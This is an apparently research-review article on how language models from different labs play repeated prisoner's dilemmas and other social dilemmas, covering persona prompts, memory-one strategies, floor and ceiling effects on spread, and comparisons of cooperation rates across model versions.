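# Persona prompts and cooperation in repeated games across different labs' language models

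## Repeated games, persona prompts and how to tell whether models converge

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed similar puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences. The experimental method goes back to Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated game in 1980.

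More recently the players have often been large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter describes the rules and the earlier moves in words, and the model answers with its next move. Some experimenters also add a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model who it is or what it wants, such as "You are selfish". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI each train their own models, so there is no strong reason to expect the models to play alike without a persona prompt. Adding one might remove the differences, so that any model told to be selfish plays like any other, or each model might keep a recognisable way of playing whatever its persona.

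### The game, once and repeated

In a single round each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will choose. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. A player's points depend on both moves:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
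| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. A player can work this out from its own payoffs, without assuming anything about the other player. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

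Other numbers give the same game as long as the four payoffs keep this order. Researchers usually also require mutual cooperation to yield more than the average of the highest and lowest payoffs (here, 3 versus 2.5). Otherwise the players could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other.

In a repeated game, players can respond to a defection. A partner playing the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If *p* is the probability that another round follows, a player who always cooperates with this partner earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting when *p* is one half or more. Game theorists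 call *p* the "shadow of the future", since a player stands to lose more by defecting now when another round is more likely.

Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone. The game is useful for comparing models partly because theory allows several quite different ways of playing.

A known last round undermines cooperation. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round 10, so both players treat it as a single-round game and defect. In round 9 they already know that both will defect in round 10, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

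Its assumptions are demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A slight doubt anywhere in the chain can make cooperation worthwhile for much of the game. Each player must also keep believing that the other is rational, even after a long run of cooperation that two rational players would never have begun. People play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

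In the last round, defecting earns more against any partner and under any belief about that partner, as Pal and colleagues stress. A model that cooperates in an announced final round therefore gives up points, and one that defects there need not have reasoned all the way back to round 1. When two studies disagree, it matters how each described the game's length to the models. Pal and colleagues spoke of "several rounds" in their main experiment, whereas Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, announced ten rounds.

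### Strategies that look back one round

Most studies report a cooperation rate, the share of a model's decisions that are cooperative. Game theorists often describe the rule behind those decisions as a memory-one strategy, which consists of five probabilities of cooperating. One applies to the first round, and the other four each apply after one possible outcome of the previous round: CC (both cooperated), CD (only the player cooperated), DC (only the other player cooperated) and DD (both defected).

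The table gives six well-known strategies in this form, as Pal and colleagues list them. The last four columns show how many times each strategy cooperates in ten rounds against a partner who defects only in round 3, one who defects in rounds 3 and 4, one who always defects, and a copy of itself.

| Strategy | First; CC, CD, DC, DD | Round 3 | Rounds 3 and 4 | Always | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
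| Always cooperate | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always defect | 0; 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1; 1, 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 1; 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1; 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Forgiver | 1; 1, 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and changes one that earned 1 or 0. Both strategies share their first three numbers with grim trigger and Forgiver, because all four open with cooperation, keep cooperating while the partner does, and retaliate by defecting in the round after the partner defects.

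These strategies differ in when, if ever, they return to cooperation after defecting. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), which gave Forgiver its name, explains the difference this way. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation only if the partner has just cooperated, and win-stay, lose-shift returns only if the partner has just defected. Forgiver returns in either case, and grim trigger never does.

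The name Forgiver can mislead. If forgiveness means cooperating in the round after the other player defected, Forgiver forgives only when both players had defected. It always retaliates when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), a player's forgiveness score also falls if it keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating, which is a choice made after DC. Scores for forgiveness can therefore measure different habits.

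When the partner cooperates in every round except round 3, Forgiver cooperates in rounds 1 to 3, retaliates once in round 4, and cooperates from round 5 to the end, for a total of nine cooperative rounds. Grim trigger also cooperates in rounds 1 to 3 but defects in all seven remaining rounds. Grim trigger still scores higher, with 41 points to Forgiver's 29, because this partner follows a fixed script and keeps cooperating however often grim trigger exploits it.

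Each of the two strategies cooperates in all ten rounds against its own copy. An experimenter who let models play only against themselves would record 100 per cent cooperation for both and might conclude that they play alike. Because no player defects in these games, the experimenter can't see how either strategy responds to defection. *NetworkGames* (2025), a simulation with personality-driven agents, notes in a footnote that tit-for-tat reduces to always cooperate in self-play. Han and colleagues make the more general point that two models with identical cooperation rates can follow fundamentally different rules.

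A single defection in round 3 does not distinguish all four strategies either. In that game, tit-for-tat makes the same moves as Forgiver, and win-stay, lose-shift makes the same moves as grim trigger, because no round ends in mutual defection. A second defection in round 4 distinguishes the strategies in each pair, but makes Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift indistinguishable. An experimenter needs both games to tell all four strategies apart.

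Pal and colleagues avoid the problem by asking each model directly what it would do in each of the five situations, fifty times per situation, and they find real models whose answers match several rules in the table. But the model sees only the last round, whereas a model in a played game usually sees the whole history and may respond to it differently. Han and colleagues compare each ten-round record from played games with always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, and separately count the records that fit exactly one rule, several rules or none. They present the closest match as a resemblance, since it is often impossible to identify the rule behind a record from ten rounds.

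None of these strategies is best in all conditions, so playing one of them does not by itself make a model's play good or bad. Forgiver's reputation comes from a game in which players move in turn and occasionally make mistakes. In simulations with a 5 per cent error rate and a benefit three times the cost of cooperating, Zagorsky and colleagues found that 77 per cent of random starting populations settled into a mixture dominated by Forgiver. When both players move at once, as in the experiments by Pal and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, two Forgivers recover less easily. After one accidental defection, they exploit each other in alternate rounds until another accident breaks the pattern.

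Forgiver also has a weakness against a constant defector. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. If the game may stop after any round, the defector earns slightly more than it would by cooperating, because the 5 comes before the 1. Forgiver is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the infinite game with these payoffs, but not if there is any chance of the game stopping.

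### Kinds of persona prompt

Persona prompts range from a few words to a full character sketch. The shortest include goal sentences, which state an aim. Pal and colleagues tried adding nine different single sentences to the rules, including "Maximize your own number of points" and "Think about fair outcomes". Disposition labels describe an agent's character without stating an aim. Han and colleagues told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and did not tell agents their partners' labels.

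Personality profiles are more detailed. Some describe a person with an occupation and a temperament. One that Phelps and Russell used in experiments on GPT-3.5, quoted by Pal and colleagues, begins "You are a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". Others draw on personality psychology, often the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), each agent has a score on each trait. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) uses adjectives instead, describing an agreeable agent as "kind, warm, sympathetic" and a disagreeable one as "unkind, cold, harsh". *NetworkGames* uses sixteen personality types.

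The experimenter introduces an attitude at a different point, when asking the model to write a complete strategy before play begins. The request names the strategy's disposition, such as aggressive. Willis and colleagues, whose study Pal and colleagues summarise, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, and the models then turned these into Python code. The code plays the game, and the model makes no further decisions. A "neutral" attitude is still an instruction, unlike a neutral condition, where the prompt has no persona.

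These prompts leave the model different amounts of freedom. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", another of the nine sentences, nearly tells the model to defect. If all models defect under it, they have followed an instruction, which is weak evidence that they would agree on anything else. "Maximize your own number of points" gives a goal but doesn't say how to reach it. One model might defect because defection is the dominant strategy in a single round, and another might cooperate because it expects retaliation. Both agreement and disagreement are therefore more informative under a sentence like this.

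Fontana and colleagues object that personas push a model towards a predetermined behaviour, such as altruism or selfishness, and hide how it would play otherwise. That is a good reason to run a neutral condition alongside any persona, but a fully neutral prompt may not exist. In their own basic instructions, Fontana and colleagues tell the model to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run", which closely resembles a goal sentence. Pal and colleagues tell the model that its final reward is its total points, and Han and colleagues tell it to minimise its total penalty in a story about a criminal interrogation. It is therefore safer to compare a persona with the neutral condition in the same study than to compare cooperation rates under neutral prompts across studies.

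### Persona effect, spread and convergence

The persona effect of a model is its cooperation rate under a cooperative persona minus its rate under a selfish one. A model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time under the first and 30 per cent under the second has an effect of +50 percentage points. A negative effect means that the model cooperates more under the selfish persona. The effect is calculated for each model separately and doesn't show how often the model cooperates under either persona. A model with rates of 100 and 50 per cent has the same effect as one with rates of 50 and 0 per cent.

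Spread is how much the models' cooperation rates differ under the same prompt. Researchers can measure it as a range, the highest rate minus the lowest, or as a standard deviation. Dividing the spread under a persona by the spread in the neutral condition gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the persona brought the rates closer together. Han and colleagues gave every agent one of the two labels, so they had no neutral condition. Their data give a persona effect for each model but not this ratio.

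Convergence requires both a ratio below 1 and more similar rules, because models can cooperate at the same rate while following different rules, as Forgiver and tit-for-tat do in the round-3 game. The rules are easy to compare when a study has measured the five probabilities. If every model defects in all five situations, then every model plays always defect and the convergence is real. A low cooperation rate from played games is harder to interpret. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each cooperate once in ten rounds and always defect never cooperates, so the three look almost the same. If the partner always cooperated, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would cooperate in all ten rounds, while always defect would still never cooperate.

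Average cooperation rates near 0 or 100 per cent cause a further difficulty because they leave models little room to differ, which statisticians call a floor or ceiling effect. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, show that on any scale with limits the average restricts how much the values can vary, and an average exactly at a limit permits no variation. For yes-or-no data with a proportion *p* of yes answers, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 when *p* is 50 per cent and 0.22 when *p* is 5 per cent. Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, proves more generally that, for a given average, the standard deviation is largest when every value, with at most one exception, is at one limit or the other. Five models that average 50 per cent cooperation can differ by as much as 100 percentage points, but five that average 5 per cent can differ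 by at most 25, with one model at 25 per cent and the other four at zero.

A persona that drives all models towards zero cooperation will thus usually shrink the spread between them, however it affects the way they play. Statistical tests do not protect against mistaking this for convergence. In simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods*, differences between groups shrank towards zero at the floor and ceiling, and equivalence tests then tended to indicate that the groups were the same.

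The ceiling matters most for cooperative personas. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* reports that low agreeableness had large effects on teams of models while high agreeableness had little effect, and suggests that training had already made the models about as agreeable as a prompt could make them. Those teams were collaborating on tasks, not playing the prisoner's dilemma, but the same limit applies to a model that cooperates in nearly every round without being told to. Almost all of the persona effect in such a model will come from selfish personas.

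The floor can greatly distort the comparison, as an invented case shows. Three models cooperate 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time in the neutral condition. A selfish persona then divides each model's odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating over the chance of defecting) by twenty, which lowers the rates to 2.1, 4.8 and 10.4 per cent. The odds of the most cooperative model are still more than five times those of the least cooperative one, as they were before. But the range of the rates has fallen from 40 points to about 8, a ratio of 0.21, which looks like strong convergence.

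The same numbers help distinguish a shared shift from a model-by-persona interaction. In a shared shift, the persona moves all models by the same amount. If each loses 20 points, the persona has a large effect, but the models have not converged because the spread is unchanged. In an interaction, the size or direction of the change depends on the model. The spread can only narrow if the persona affects some models differently from others, so any narrowing involves an interaction on the scale of measurement. But an interaction can also drive models apart or change their order.

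An interaction may appear on one scale and not on another. The three invented models lose 28, 45 and 60 percentage points, which is an interaction in percentages, but the odds fall by the same factor in all three. *Non-significant p-values?* illustrates this for logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no decisions, where a constant difference in log-odds produces unequal differences in probability. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the general case, in which a change of scale removes an interaction.

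Some researchers correct the spread for the position of the average, but the corrections can disagree when there are few models. Mestdagh divides the standard deviation by the largest value possible for that average and number of observations. For the invented models, this raises the ratio from 0.21 to about 1.07, so the convergence disappears. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* proposes dividing the variance by the product of the average's distances from the two limits. The square root of that measure gives a ratio of 0.46, because the formula does not account for there being only three models. A single ratio cannot settle whether five models converge when their rates lie close to a limit, and the five probabilities are better evidence.

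If a selfish persona lowers cooperation in one model and raises it in another, as Han and colleagues observed under some payoffs, the interaction between persona and model does not depend on the scale. Any rescaling that keeps the rates in order leaves the two changes in opposite directions, so it cannot make them equal. The spread may not show this interaction at all. If three models go from 30, 50 and 70 per cent to 70, 50 and 30, the spread stays the same and the ratio is exactly 1, although two of the models have changed by 40 percentage points in opposite directions.

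## How the labs' models play when no persona is assigned

Models play differently when no persona is assigned, so a persona could make them play more alike. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. In the ten games that involve cooperation, GPT-5 Nano chose the cooperative move 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of the cooperation rate across all 25 models was about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in coordination games and in games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons.

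### Affonso's experiment

Each prompt explained the rules and payoffs in words, gave the number of rounds, listed every earlier move and asked for the next one. Affonso took this layout from Elif Akata and colleagues, whose experiments had shown that GPT-4 defected permanently after a partner's first defection. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two moves and changed from game to game, so a model could not just pick the word "cooperate". There was no system prompt or persona. Affonso had registered versions with goals, personality prompts and cover stories but did not run them at scale. The data therefore show how the models differ without a persona, but not whether a persona would remove those differences.

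The cooperation rate pools four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games (in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot) and three other group dilemmas. One version of the prisoner's dilemma pays 7 points for exploiting a cooperator, so players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. A middling cooperation rate in that game could therefore be a sign of good coordination.

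The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, five times per combination. The other nine, larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect, once per combination. Each model in the first group played between 262 and 616 cooperation games, and each in the second played between 56 and 90.

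The table gives percentages for 18 of the models. "After C" and "After D" are the model's cooperation rates in the round after its partner cooperated or defected. "Partner" is the share of rounds 1 to 9 in which the partner cooperated, calculated from Affonso's counts. A dash means Affonso printed no last-round figure.

| Model | Cooperation | After C | After D | Round 10 | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
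| *Fixed opponents only* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | – | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 52 |
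| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | – | 53 |
| *Fixed opponents and other models* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | – | 62 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | – | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | – | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | – | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | – | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | – | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 27 |
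| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 31 |

### Retaliation and return

Most of these models reciprocate. All nine large ones retaliated after more than 90 per cent of their partners' defections. They varied much more in how often they answered cooperation with cooperation, from 34 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 93 per cent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected almost regardless of what their partners did.

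Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso writes that no known strategy or heuristic produces this pattern, but a player that mostly defects and leans towards win-stay, lose-shift would show it, because a player using that strategy switches from defecting to cooperating only after its partner has defected.

Affonso further divides the reciprocating models, classing most Claude models as "strict reciprocators", close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger. The evidence for this division is weak. Affonso defines a grudge-holder as a model that cooperates after fewer than 3 per cent of defections. Gemini 3 Pro did so after 5 of 181 defections and Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179, a difference of three moves. GPT-4.1 also meets the definition, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator, so the grudge-holder category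 contains only Google's models.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after a partner who defected has gone back to cooperating. Affonso's "After C" rate combines those rounds with the rounds after mutual cooperation, which makes the two strategies hard to tell apart.

Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation less often than the large Claude models, at 77.5 per cent against roughly 90. Much of that gap comes from the last round, in which Gemini 3 Pro always defected and which makes up one in nine of the rounds counted. If its partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as before, Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation about 87 per cent of the time in the earlier rounds. Before the last round, then, it played much more like Claude than the two labels suggest.

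### What Claude's last-round cooperation shows

The models were told that round 10 was the last. In experiments with people, 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the last round, according to Affonso. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of its 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 30.4 per cent to zero. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1 per cent to one of its 68 games, so Google's models aren't the only ones that suddenly defect at the end. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated at all, never exceeding 2.7 per cent in any round.

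Cooperation by two of the Claude models barely changed in the final round. Opus 4.6 went from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 58.9, while Opus 4.5 fell from 64.8 to 56.3. Affonso's abstract reports 57 per cent cooperation in the final round for Anthropic's frontier models in general, but Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9 to 32.2.

Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something valued for its own sake, and notes that fairness comes up in their written reasoning even in round 10. Affonso also acknowledges that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. This second explanation deserves more weight than it gets. Claude's cooperation depends heavily on its partner's last move, so its average in any round depends on how many partners have just defected.

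Tit-for-tat is a useful comparison because it has no values and ignores when the game ends. Affonso used thirteen fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. If they follow their standard definitions, tit-for-tat would always cooperate in round 10 with six of them: always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift, a more generous tit-for-tat, and a strategy whose punishments grow with each defection. It would cooperate half the time with a random player, and with up to three others depending on their opening moves, which Affonso does not specify. Its overall cooperation rate in round 10 would therefore be between 50 and 73 per cent. Claude's 57 per cent is within this range, but that figure also includes the six games that are not prisoner's dilemmas.

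The figure is therefore about what we would expect from a model that reciprocates and ignores the end of the game. Claude still differs from Gemini 3 in giving up points that Gemini takes, but this isn't evidence of a value held for its own sake. A better test would separate the last-round moves by what the partner did in round 9, which Affonso's public data should allow.

Models can also match a partner's behaviour when doing so lowers their own payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. GPT-4o argued for defecting in this game because the partner had a competitive reputation and both players had defected in the previous round.

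A group game shows more clearly whether a model cooperates when doing so benefits no one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a stated probability. When that probability was zero, contributing lowered a player's own payoff and helped nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 20.9 units on average, about as much as when the risk was real. When the prompt was worded more plainly and said that only its own payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3 units. Its cooperation therefore looks more like a default for games with no stated goal than a commitment.

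The best evidence for cooperation as an end in itself comes from a newer Claude model and a different kind of experiment. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, had models choose how to divide credits and tasks between themselves and another model. In the basic version, the other model would never learn of the choice, while in a second version, future partners would see a record of it. A model that cooperates only to earn a good reputation should be more generous in the second version. GPT-5.6 Sol was, but Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed because it already gave as much weight to the other model's credits as to its own.

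Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable's cooperation is mostly not a means to something else, at least in this setting. But when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' dispositions are not very "sticky" and can change dramatically with framing.

### Does a way of playing belong to a lab or to a version?

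Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation and supports this with a table of averages and ranges for each developer, but ran no formal test because each has so few models. By a rough calculation from the published rates, differences between developers account for about 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and differences among each developer's own models account for the rest. Without Anthropic, the developer accounts for about 2 per cent. OpenAI's and Google's models have nearly the same spread of cooperation rates, from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent respectively.

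The models' written reasoning gives a similar result to their cooperation rates. Affonso converted 41,520 short explanations into numbers based on their vocabulary and computed a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each developer's models form a tight cluster and is negative when models are closer to other developers' models. The overall score was 0.001, with Anthropic's models averaging 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60. On this evidence, only Anthropic's models are recognisable as a group by their vocabulary.

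Claude's lead comes partly from having more cooperative opponents. Haiku 4.5 cooperated far less than Opus 4.6, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's partners also cooperated less, in 50 per cent of rounds compared with 72 per cent for Opus's partners. If Haiku responded to its partners' moves as before but faced Opus's mix of partners, its cooperation after round 1 would rise from about 37 to 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Opus. The opponents would then explain a little under half of the gap. This estimate is rough because a partner's cooperation also depends on the model's own earlier moves.

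The small models are easier to compare across generations because they played against the same kinds of opponent. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), and its Nano models from 15.1 (GPT-4.1) to 1.5 (GPT-5). Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8 (Gemini 3).

Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is smaller as well as newer. The decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold. Affonso also warns that customers who replace GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. This is wrong, because the share of defections rises from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is not quite double.

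Neither company's trend holds among its larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 per cent of decisions, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 and GPT-5.4 in 48.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7. The two GPT-5 versions differ by about 25 points and the two Gemini versions by about 20, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap within either pair. Testing one model per lab therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the lab or from the version. This also limits the finding in *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) that strategies written by four Chinese labs' models differed.

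### The portraits of 2025

Earlier studies had already found that different labs' models play differently. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of identical models play a donation game over several generations, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up much better off than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros described how models played the prisoner's dilemma. They called Gemini ruthless, OpenAI's models trusting and Claude forgiving.

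There were seven tournaments, each run once. Most started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In these, every player played all the others, and the better scorers had more copies in the next phase. After every round, the match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending, so the players couldn't know which round would be the last. The prompt included an instruction to maximise total score, so it was close to assigning a goal and not strictly neutral.

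When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini cooperated at similar rates, 85 and 88 per cent. When that chance was 75 per cent, most matches lasted only a round or two, and Gemini cooperated 2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o Mini 96 per cent. The OpenAI model died out in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the difference to Gemini's attention to time. In a sample of the models' explanations, about 95 per cent of Gemini's and 76 per cent of GPT-4o Mini's referred in some way to how long the game might last.

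Other models also fail to cooperate more in longer relationships. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most of the small open models in the same experiment either stayed highly cooperative in both conditions or cooperated more with changing partners.

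The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also included a random player and a program that tries to infer its partner's strategy. The three language models cooperated at almost the same rate, between 92.5 and 95.8 per cent, but responded very differently to exploitation. In the round after they cooperated and their partner defected, Gemini cooperated 9 per cent of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47 per cent and Claude 63 per cent.

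These percentages probably rest on few decisions, since opponents seldom defected. They also depend on who the model plays. GPT-4o Mini forgave exploitation only 15.5 per cent of the time in the earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, where most of its opponents were classic strategies. So a rate in Payne and Alloui-Cros' "strategic fingerprint" can change threefold for the same version of a model when its opponents change.

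Affonso's data also include GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 2025 tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 88 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 per cent. In Affonso's games, the rates were 50 and 28.5 per cent. The two studies differ in how games end, the opponents, the mix of games and the stated goal, and the models' levels of cooperation do not carry over from one to the other. In both studies, though, GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and was more willing to cooperate after a defection.

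Later versions reversed much of the 2025 pattern. OpenAI's earlier model was trusting, but GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperate, and GPT-5.4 reciprocates but rarely forgives. Claude still cooperates at a high rate but is no longer lenient. Haiku 4.5 cooperated after only 5 per cent of defections, whereas Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63 per cent of exploitations and 40 per cent of mutual defections. Different partners may explain some of that drop, but probably not all. Gemini is still quick to punish, but it is no longer the least cooperative of the three, since Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more than any OpenAI model that Affonso tested.

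A distinctive way of playing therefore seems to belong to a model version more than to a lab. The large Claude models are the best candidates for an exception because their cooperation rates are within 2.5 points of one another, but they come from only two neighbouring generations, 4.5 and 4.6, and they play differently from one another in the last round.

### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most tests of later models use other social dilemmas, so their results are only loosely comparable with Affonso's.

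In the group game of Huynh and colleagues, which assigned no persona, the models again behaved differently in the last round. When the pool entered that round short of its target by exactly one equal share from each player, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1 per cent. Qwen stopped contributing just as often when its share was not needed, so it was apparently reacting to the round number. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly stopped only when the other players' shares would be enough to reach the target.

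A final contribution in this game can be in a player's own interest if the risk is high enough and the others contribute. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept contributing to the end even when the risk was zero and it had nothing to gain. Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite at the end of Affonso's games, which is another reason not to treat end-of-game defection as a Google trait.

The newest models with any data of this kind are GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five copies of the same model in a grid world where apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Opus 5.5 earned the most, but every team eventually picked all the apples. The experiment covered three randomly generated worlds and did not produce a cooperation rate comparable to those from the prisoner's dilemma.

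These signatures may depend on the wording of the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The agents were given a persona, but the researchers also varied the description of the game itself. Describing it in terms of morality or risk changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 19 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 3. Rewriting the persona in a more descriptive style, with the same strategic content, lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate from 98 to 23 per cent, a larger difference than that between Affonso's most and least cooperative models.

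## Stated goals and the rules by which five models answer the last round

A stated goal can make models play more alike or less alike, depending on how much it leaves to interpretation. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to the rules of the prisoner's dilemma and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. All five defected almost every time when told to "Exploit the other agent as much as possible". When told to "Maximize your own number of points", three defected while GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating, so the models differed more than they had with no added sentence.

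### From fifty answers to a strategy

Each question was a separate request, so the model had no memory of earlier ones. The prompt described two options, L and R, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, in an interaction that would last several rounds. L was the cooperative option, though the prompt never used that word. The prompt then either announced the first round or reported one outcome of the previous round, for example that the model had chosen L and the other agent R, so the model got 0 points and the other agent 5. The model had to reply with a single letter.

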